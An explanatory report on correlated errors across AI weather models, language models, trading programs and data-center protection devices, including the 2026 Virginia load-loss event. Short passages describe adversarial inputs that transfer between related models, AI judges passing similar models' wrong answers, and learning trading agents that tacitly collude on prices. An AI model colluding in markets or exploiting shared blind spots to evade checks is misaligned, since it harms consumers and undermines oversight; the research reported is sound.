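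AI weather models depend on shared data both when developers train them and when forecasters run them. Most developers train their models on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1950 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To produce a forecast, a model also needs an *analysis*, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines millions of observations with a recent short forecast. *HealDA* (2026) notes that leading models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and GenCast assume access to a high-quality analysis from a traditional system, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis.

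These forecasts have begun to reach energy companies and traders. ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, became operational in February 2025, and *Beyond Resolution* (2025) cites its speed as an advantage for forecasting renewable energy in the Alps. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) adapts a general AI weather model for grid use. According to *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), the first AI weather models were adopted most readily in technology platforms and financial models.

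A shared error could matter even if each company buys its forecasts from a different supplier. If every forecast overestimates the wind for tomorrow evening, each utility will schedule too few other power stations, and the utilities will all try to buy electricity in the same hour.

### How much error the models have in common

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured the overlap directly. Some of them work for an energy trading company, RWE Trading Americas. They ran ten AI weather models on 30 dates, starting all of them from ERA5, and compared the forecasts with what ERA5 later showed. At each point on the map, they separated the average error of the ten models from each model's departure from that average. The shared part of the error is

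(average error)² / average of (error²)

with both quantities averaged over the globe. If the ten models had equally large and independent errors, this would be about 0.1, because averaging ten independent errors reduces their squared size to a tenth. For the large-scale pressure pattern, Garg and colleagues found 0.50 after one day, a peak of 0.62 around day eight and 0.59 on day 15. For temperature near the ground, the figure was 0.56 after one day and stayed above 0.53.

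The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.51 after one day and about 0.60 after a week. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, the ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models after one day and 1.6 after a week. Suppose ten utilities in a region each typically misjudge the power they will need by 100 MW. If their errors are independent, the total error is typically about 316 MW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 742 MW, and the region needs correspondingly larger reserves. This example is hypothetical, because none of these researchers studied how the forecasts affected decisions by utilities or traders.

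Garg and colleagues left out physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations of motion and heat, so their result does not show whether AI has made forecasts more alike. If ten utilities used to buy the same physics-based forecast, their forecast errors were identical, and switching to ten different AI models would make those errors less alike.

It is also unclear why the errors overlap. Garg and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to the atmosphere, where small errors double about every day and a half until no model can predict the details. If so, some days would be hard for every model to forecast, much as some inputs are hard for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. But all ten models had the same starting data and, for the most part, the same training record, which could also make their errors overlap. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The models'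 designs had some effect. At scales below about 800 kilometers, models of the same type had more similar errors than models of different types.

An experiment with two weather models gives some idea of how much the starting data contributes to forecast error. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting data for GraphCast until its forecasts matched the later weather as closely as possible. This reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by an average of 86 percent. The same adjusted data never improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts by more than 21 percent. Most of the gain apparently came from offsetting GraphCast's own faults, because both models should have benefited about equally if the adjustments had mainly corrected errors in the starting data.

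Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting data only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. The starting data therefore seems to contain some error that harms both models, but much of each model's error is specific to that model.

A physics-based forecast may not be a very independent check on an AI forecast if both come from the same center. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) compared temperature forecasts for sites across the United Kingdom. They found that ECMWF's AI and physics-based forecasts were "not very diverse", and that combining either one with a forecast from the Met Office, the UK's weather service, worked better than combining the two ECMWF forecasts. The Met Office model also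 uses a much finer grid, which may partly explain the difference.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the models make in the same direction. Such errors are a particular concern in extreme weather, when electricity demand can be highest. Garg and colleagues examined two heat waves and two cold spells, and found that the models shared a larger bias in the cold. Five days ahead, all ten models underestimated the severity of the Texas freeze of February 2021. Their underestimate grew by 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation that the cold departed from normal. The bias was less uniform in heat, and AIFS had almost none in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave.

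### When the shared record is wrong

Researchers often use ERA5 both to train AI forecasting models and to score their forecasts, so when a model reproduces a mistake in ERA5, the mistake is scored as correct. *MAUSAM* (2025) compared several AI models with 458 weather stations during the South Asian monsoon. The models' errors were larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5, and by day 15 they were about twice as large. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a station measures one spot while a model predicts the average over a square many kilometers wide.

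In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026), Christensen, Barker and colleagues found an error in ERA5 that had passed its plausibility check. The software behind ERA5 rejects a station's temperature if it differs by more than 7.5°C from a short forecast for the same time. A group of stations in Ethiopia often misses the 06:00 UTC report and sends one at 09:00 UTC instead, when it is noon there and much warmer. The software compares this later reading with the 06:00 forecast. The difference usually exceeds the limit, but sometimes it falls just below it and the software accepts the reading. ERA5 then shows temperatures up to 5°C too high across an area about 1,000 kilometers wide. This happened on about 7 percent of days in 2014–2016. ECMWF's operational analysis contained the same error.

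The mistake had little effect on GraphCast, even though Google DeepMind had trained the model on ERA5. When its starting data contained the false warmth, typically about 3°C, its forecasts for six hours later were only about 0.1°C colder than on other days. Christensen and colleagues discovered the problem because GraphCast's forecasts disagreed with ERA5. So a faulty shared source does not always produce faulty results, and a model trained on it can help expose its errors. But the researchers tested only GraphCast, and the false warmth appeared only near the ground, where it conflicted with the temperatures in the air above. A model would be much less likely to discount an error that was consistent across all its inputs.

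## AI models that make the same mistakes

The ten AI weather models made many of the same errors. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, also share many errors with one another, even when competing companies build them. *Algorithmic monoculture* originally meant that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, but researchers now also use the term for separate models that behave in much the same way. Ten water utilities could buy AI controllers from ten different companies, and all ten controllers could still err on the same day.

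### How models come to err alike

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the same public web pages, so several models may learn an error that many pages repeat. Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a method called *distillation*, which can pass on the older models' mistakes. Most developers use similar network designs and similar methods of teaching a model to follow instructions. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues attribute hidden similarities between model families to shared training text, distillation and the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

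Products with different names may also contain the same *base model*, a general model that companies adapt for their own purposes, and customers can't always tell. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

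### Chance agreement and shared errors

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two systems are wrong on the same cases, beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. In this invented result, the numbers in parentheses are what chance would produce:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 850 (810) | 50 (90) |
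| Model A wrong | 50 (90) | 50 (10) |

The models are both right or both wrong on 900 questions, about 10% more than the 820 expected by chance. They are both wrong on 50 of those, five times as many as expected by chance, and the correlation between their errors is 0.44. Accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show.

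Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same question. If each question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, their answers will match a third of the time, or on about 17 of the 50 questions. If their answers match on 30, the models probably tend to make the same mistakes. The direction of an error also matters for water tower controllers, because if half overestimate demand and half underestimate it, their effects on the power grid partly cancel out.

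### How a better algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

People often worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once in unusual conditions, just as one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

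In one model, two companies each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each company can rank candidates using its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other company's evaluator, or using an algorithm that gives both companies the same ranking.

The following example uses one of the paper's ranking models with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either company. Each company's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The average value of the person a company hires is:

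| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Company uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A company gains by using the algorithm, whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, each does slightly worse than if neither had. With separate evaluators, one company can hire a good candidate whom the other has underrated. With a shared ranking, neither company hires the candidate the algorithm ranks last, who is the best one 12.7 percent of the time. The best candidate goes unhired less often, 11.6 percent of the time, when the companies use separate evaluators.

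Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some level of algorithmic accuracy will produce this result whenever two conditions hold:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either one is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking.
2. The company that hires second does better, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

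These conditions do not always hold. In one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a company can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both companies gain from using it. The loss was about 4 percent in one of the paper's examples, though it can be much larger in others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

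The theorem depends on companies competing for the same candidates, so it does not show that utilities sharing a model would run their pumps worse. But utilities may face a similar incentive. Each has good reason to buy the most accurate controller, and if that makes the region's controllers more alike, each bears only part of any resulting harm.

### People whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They divided the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each independently rejected 10 percent of applicants, 0.1 percent of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the observed rate is 2 percent, the ratio is 20.

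To test whether shared training data raises this ratio, they trained models for related tasks on US census and German credit data, giving the models either the same records or different records from the same dataset. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, though not in every test. Individual error rates were nearly identical either way, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference.

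Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Models trained only on a set of celebrity photographs failed together more than models adapted from CLIP, a large model for images and text, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the photographs. In language tasks, models were most alike when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a final layer. Products that share a base model are therefore worth testing for shared errors, but they may not have any.

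Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real resumes and 20 employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a different language model, about 20 percent received none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs. In a second simulation, employers hired the best people when they used recent models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy helped the employers more than greater variety would have.

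Raghavan later co-wrote a more skeptical paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

### Measuring the overlap

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to test questions, as published on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent by chance. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

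More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. On the HELM leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, coming from the same company added 6.6, and having the same network design added 7.6.

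Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as Kim and colleagues' largest dataset.

Both studies found that shared errors make AI models less reliable as judges of other models. If a judge would make the same mistake as the model it is checking, it marks the wrong answer as correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, although the smaller model had scored only 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It also judged 67 percent of a Llama model's answers correct, compared with that model's multiple-choice score of 51 percent. A utility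 that used one AI model to check another's commands could have the same problem.

Several studies from 2026 show how shared errors weaken a vote:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.
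- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.
- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent models.

A high correlation between models' errors is harder to interpret when the models predict uncertain events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because even two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and so make the same error on every toss. The figures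 for people come from a different study, so the gap between models and people may partly reflect different questions.

### Are the shared mistakes just hard questions?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested whether this could explain the leaderboard results. They used a formula from educational testing:

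P(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the AI model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* is how strongly ability affects the chance of a correct answer. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. After Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty this way, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But this method can also hide shared errors. It estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that every model gets wrong because of a shared weakness just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem alike, but they did once the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers could not tell whether HELM's models were independent or so alike that the method failed. They did find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had more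 varied models. Those models fell into clusters that matched their developers and families better than the subjects they were good at.

An operator estimating how often ten controllers will fail together should compare them with fully independent controllers, because a joint failure does the same damage whether its cause is a hard case or shared training data. An operator deciding whether a different supplier would help should adjust that comparison for how hard each case is, because a new model may do no better on a case that is hard for every model.

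Other recent results are mixed. Ali (*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, 2026) found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. The remaining pattern was barely statistically significant, and Ali linked it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates. A preference for the letter C can cause shared errors on a multiple-choice test, but it would not affect a pump controller, which does not choose between lettered answers.

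In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared all 703 pairs among 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They found more shared errors than chance would produce, even after allowing for some wrong answers being especially tempting. However, they calculated the expected rate of joint errors from each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could explain part of the excess.

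Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. Large savings suggest that the texts share patterns. Once they removed the effect of character frequency, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess error agreement as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Similarity in the meaning of the responses made almost no difference. An operator could run this comparison without access to the models' internal workings, but they have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

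### Do stronger models fail together more often?

Models' errors can become more correlated even as joint failures become less common. Suppose two older models each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. Two newer models each get 50 wrong, including 25 in common. Joint failures fall from 60 to 25, but the chance that one model is wrong when the other is wrong rises from 30 to 50 percent.

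This would happen if developers removed each model's individual mistakes faster than the mistakes that models share. *Three Ceilings* assumes this, citing the two 2025 studies. An operator using two of the newer models would be safer overall, but the second model would be less useful as a check on the first. The operator could lose some of the gain by removing other safeguards because the models seemed so accurate.

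It is less clear whether the trend has continued among the strongest recent models. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI judgments with those of people in psychology experiments, finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two strong models from different companies, tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. One pair cannot show whether this overlap is increasing. Researchers also still need to test the 2025 trend with a method that accounts for question difficulty without hiding blind spots that the models share.

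### Inputs that mislead several models

An attacker can design an input that makes an AI model fail, for example by making small changes to an image or adding misleading text to a document. The same input sometimes works on models the attacker has never examined, which security researchers call *transfer*. An attacker could therefore develop an input on a freely available model and use it against a utility's private one. Transfer is unreliable, but it tends to work better between models with similar training or a common base, so buying from several suppliers provides less protection if their models are closely related.

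### Trading programs that act together

Financial markets provide some of the clearest experiments on AI systems that affect one another without exchanging messages. Each program reads market prices, and its trades change the prices the others read.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes simulations in which programs learned by trial and error how to set prices or trade. In one, competing sellers' programs learned to charge more than they could have in a competitive market. If one cut its price, the others' responses made the cut unprofitable. In another, trading programs with private information learned to trade on it cautiously, which kept profits high for all of them. The programs did not communicate with each other, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

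The survey gives two explanations for the cautious trading. The programs may have learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation. This kind of coordination arose only when prices did not reflect information too well and the informed traders' advantage was not too large. Alternatively, the programs may all have wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable. Coordination from this shared bias persisted even in efficient markets. It is closer to the case of the ten pumps, because the programs behaved alike without responding to one another's strategies.

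In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made much more similar choices than people did, even when they gained nothing by agreeing. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that simulated markets of language models settle less reliably on the competitive price than markets of people do. Using different models may not prevent such behavior. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), groups of sellers that used several models were not always less likely to collude than groups that used one. Letting the sellers send messages did make collusion more likely.

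These experiments provide better evidence of coordination than of *herding*, in which many traders buy or sell at once. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes herding by similar language models as plausible rather than observed. Herding could have a large effect. Suppose 100 programs each buy or sell 1,000 shares, with equal probability. If they decide independently, purchases and sales will typically differ by about 10,000 shares. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is about 71,000 shares, even though each program still trades only 1,000.

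### From test questions to infrastructure

Models taking a test all receive identical questions, but controllers in different towns may face different conditions. Suppose two towns use copies of a model that makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of conditions. If both towns always face the same conditions, their controllers fail together on 1 percent of days. If the conditions are unrelated, they fail together on only 0.01 percent of days, the same as two independently designed controllers with the same error rate. Shared errors therefore make joint failures more likely only when many systems face the same conditions at once, for example because of a regional heat wave or a shared data feed.

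For the harm to spread, the systems' actions must also add up, as they did when the ten pumps overloaded their power line. If ten hospitals use software that misreads the same kind of scan, patients at each hospital may suffer, but one hospital's mistakes do not make things worse at the others. They could if, for example, all ten hospitals sent patients to the same specialist clinic.

It is also hard to tell from test results how often *every* system would fail. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6 percent. That low rate offers little reassurance to an operator whose controllers follow a majority vote, but it matters if each town has its own controller and the grid can tolerate a few failures. Nobody can infer the probability of a rare failure during a heat wave from an error rate on exam questions, especially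 for a controller that is not a language model.

The overlap among the weather models' forecasts is more relevant evidence because all ten forecast the same day, but it doesn't show that utilities' decisions would overlap too. A more direct test would be to give controllers from several suppliers the same simulated heat wave and add up the power their pumps drew each minute.

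## Machines that react alike to the same grid disturbance

On July 22, 2026, after a single power line failed, data centers in northern Virginia that had been using about 3,800 MW switched from the grid to their own backup power within two minutes. Each responded to the voltage at its own supply, so they could act together without a shared model or data feed. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States.

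### How a disconnection changes the voltage for everyone else

A short circuit on a transmission line lowers the voltage, usually for less than a tenth of a second. Nearby data centers all measure nearly the same dip, so those with similar limits disconnect together. The grid then carries less power, which raises the voltage above its earlier level, and the frequency rises too.

Disconnecting demand raises the voltage, which helps when voltage is low, although it can raise it too far, and makes the problem worse when voltage is already high. Suppose forty data centers each use 100 MW, and every 1,000 MW that disconnects raises the local voltage by 3 percent of normal. A dip makes twenty of them disconnect, so the voltage settles at 106 percent of normal once the fault is over. Five others have an upper limit of 105 percent, so they disconnect too, which raises the voltage to 107.5 percent.

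If the last fifteen have a limit of 110 percent, the disconnections stop there. If their limit is 107 percent, they also disconnect, and the area loses all 4,000 MW. The dip is the common cause of the original twenty disconnections, and the later ones are a cascade.

### Why data centers switch to backup power

Computers tolerate only very short interruptions, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between their equipment and the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes the main types. Most use batteries, which take over instantly during a voltage dip and last long enough for a backup generator to start. These systems normally return the load to the grid quickly if the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel and starts a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the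 grid by hand.

Some data centers also count dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". It is a sensible precaution for one building because repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail. But it conflicts with *automatic reclosing*, in which a utility's breakers reconnect a line shortly after a fault because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are temporary. If the fault is permanent, each attempt to reconnect the line causes another dip.

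This conflict caused most of a similar loss on July 10, 2024. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds as breakers tried to reconnect the line. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to 25–40 percent of normal. The area lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the lost demand.

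These are ordinary protection devices with fixed limits and timers, and they would respond the same way whatever the computers behind them were doing. AI matters because it adds to this load and often concentrates it. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Location matters as much as the total because a dip affects only sites near enough to measure it. In their August findings on the July 2026 event, PJM and the local utility, Dominion, did not say how much of the lost load was AI.

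### The events of July 22, 2026

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presented PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor on a 230-kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because wrongly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. The timeline below comes from Dominion. A *capacitor bank* supplies reactive power and raises voltage, while a *reactor* absorbs reactive power and lowers voltage.

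| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:10 | Three capacitor banks presumably switch off |
| 07:56:15 | Dominion receives alarms about abnormal voltage |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Breakers at the two ends reclose in turn and open again |
| 07:56:33 | Dominion loses 2,970 MW of load |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The breakers reclose again and lock open |
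| 07:57:40 | Dominion loses another 1,099 MW, and a capacitor bank switches off |
| 07:57:54 and 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks switch off |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors switch on |

The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, more than the reported total of about 3,800 MW, which is a net figure. Demand fell by 3,869 MW in Dominion's area and by 3,779 MW across PJM (from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW). Some data centers may have returned to the grid before others left, but neither organization explained the difference.

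The recorded times don't fit together well either. PJM's demand had already fallen by the full 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion recorded the second loss. The capacitor banks listed at 07:56:10 would normally switch off because of high voltage, but Dominion didn't record any loss of load until 23 seconds later. Some entries may show when a control center received or processed a measurement rather than when the event happened.

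These times bear on why the last 1,099 MW left the grid. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes this loss to the high voltage that followed the first loss, which would make it a cascade. But Dominion recorded it only ten seconds after the last attempt to reclose the line, and concluded more generally that load had left during the reclosing. If those data centers were reacting to further voltage dips, they would have left even if the others had stayed. Records of the voltage at each site, and of which limit or counter operated, could settle the question.

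The larger loss looks much like the one in 2024. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first in both years, and Dominion recorded the loss of 2,970 MW eight seconds later. This suggests, but does not prove, that data centers were again counting dips. Dominion planned to complete a root-cause analysis in September but does not appear to have published one. It mentioned the plan in its findings on the broken conductor, so the analysis may explain the bolts better than the data centers' behavior.

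The grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. Most of the surplus power flowed to PJM's neighbors, whose imports from PJM rose by about 3,200 MW in 30 seconds. PJM told power stations to produce less and restored its balance to the permitted range in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. The capacitor banks and reactors brought the voltage down, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

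In August PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it asked for new rules, it wrote that such events had posed serious threats. Both statements can be true if the grid had enough reserves that morning but might not have enough for a larger loss. In 2025 Dominion was still running simulations to find out how large a loss would make the grid unstable.

### Did earlier repairs to the settings work?

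Dominion had two other large events between July 2024 and July 2026. The figures below come from NERC, PJM and the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

| Date | What went wrong on the line | Load that left the grid | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | A lightning arrester failed | About 1,500 MW | Mostly after hours |
| February 17, 2025 | A tree struck the line | 1,500 MW (PJM) or 1,800 MW (Dominion) | Not reported |
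| June 19, 2025 | Another fault on the line from February | About 1,300 MW | After 20 to 90 seconds |
| July 22, 2026 | A conductor pulled loose | About 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes |

The June 2025 event is the most encouraging. Dominion had worked with data centers to adjust their settings, and it credits those changes for the quick return of all 20 affected sites. But 1,300 MW of demand still disconnected at once, and the much larger loss a year later suggests that the changes had not reached enough sites or did not cover the conditions that occurred.

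Texas has the same problem as Virginia. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), NERC reviewed 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that cryptocurrency mines could lose 17 to 95 percent of their demand within milliseconds of a fault that breakers had cleared normally.

### Solar panels and inverters

Power producers had the same problem earlier. Germany once required small solar systems to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Cutting generation is the right response to a high frequency, and the rule was harmless while there were few panels. But by about 2011, roughly 10,000 MW of solar power could have switched off at that limit on a sunny day. The grid of continental Europe held only 3,000 MW in reserve for the sudden loss of a power station, so a small surplus could have turned into a severe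 shortage. Before this happened, Germany had owners modify several hundred thousand existing systems and required new ones to reduce their output gradually as frequency rose.

Many devices in California measured the frequency wrongly, unlike in Germany, where the danger came from correct measurements. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped after one of them. Most of this loss occurred because the panels' *inverters*, which convert direct current into the grid's alternating current, calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 hertz, when it had never fallen below about 59.8.

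An inverter can make this error if it calculates frequency from the time between two points on the voltage wave. At 60 hertz, a full cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds. If a short circuit shifts the wave so that one cycle seems to end a millisecond late, the inverter measures 17.7 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 56.6 hertz. Many of the inverters used similar calculations and disconnected without checking whether the next cycles gave the same result. Manufacturers largely solved the problem by adding a delay before disconnection. Most of the remaining solar loss came from inverters that stopped producing power because the voltage was low.

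### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, disconnections at high voltage led to a blackout across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Shortly after noon, power and voltage had swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, among other measures, but these steps left lines lightly loaded and raised the voltage.

Shortly before 12:33 p.m. in Spain, generation began to disconnect near Granada, and within about 20 seconds the country had lost more than 2,000 MW. Much of the lost generation had been absorbing reactive power, which helps hold voltage down, so each loss raised the voltage and brought other plants closer to their upper voltage limits. The frequency also fell, so automatic equipment disconnected pumps and then customers, as in Italy in 2003. This reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage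 further. The links to France disconnected, and the grid collapsed within seconds.

Spain's 400-kV grid could run at up to 435 kV, only 5 kV below the level at which power plants could disconnect. The usual limit elsewhere in continental Europe was 420 kV. Most Spanish wind and solar plants also kept a fixed ratio between real and reactive power, so they did not absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose. The Spanish government blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage, and blamed plants for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants.

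If PJM's explanation is right, devices in Virginia also disconnected because of rising voltage. The main difference is that Virginia lost demand while Spain lost generation. Virginia's power stations stayed connected and could help control the voltage, whereas Spain lost some of that help each time a plant disconnected. In one of Dominion's examples, generators near the fault absorbed 266 megavars of reactive power in response.

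A surplus of generation is also easier to correct than a shortage, because operators can reduce the output of power stations without cutting anyone off. It also helped that PJM lost less than 4 percent of its demand and had strong connections to its neighbors, whereas Spain and Portugal had only a few links to the rest of Europe. Virginia's data centers could still cause a more serious disturbance when demand is low, because many power stations are then already running near their minimum output and cannot reduce it much further.

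### The case for sensitive equipment

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the July event that the data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia offers a different explanation in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). He designs electrical systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services but was giving his own views. He argues that switching to batteries costs an operator almost nothing, while interrupting a rack of computers can be very expensive. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and computers cannot run for long without it. Operators chose cautious settings when data centers were too small to affect the grid, then copied the same designs from site to site.

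Savalia thinks the underlying problem is a lack of coordination. Engineers normally set protective devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first, but nobody had done this for thousands of devices in separately owned buildings. Utilities had not told data centers how often their breakers would try to reclose, so data centers had chosen their counting rules without that information.

The 2024 event supports him, because most of the lost load stayed on the grid or returned to it after the first two deep dips and disconnected only when the third completed the count. Bernabeu's explanation would fit the last 1,099 MW in 2026 better if high voltage was the cause. Both problems have the same result for the grid, but they need different repairs, because a data center can stop counting dips without accepting a wider range of voltage.

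Some sites need only to change their equipment's settings, but others need changes to manufacturers' software or a new electrical design, which can be expensive and take years. Savalia acknowledges that some existing equipment cannot ride through these disturbances. He also argues that site operators have a commercial reason to cooperate. Many want faster grid connections in return for reducing their demand on request, and a grid operator is less likely to trust such an offer after losing 3,000 MW without warning.

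### New rules for large computing sites

Grid planners need to know when data centers will disconnect, but they have often had to guess. NERC noted that operators had not anticipated the 2024 loss. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, telling grid companies to take seven actions in areas such as modeling, testing and protection. In the alert, NERC asks planners to collect each site's UPS settings and find out how quickly its load returns.

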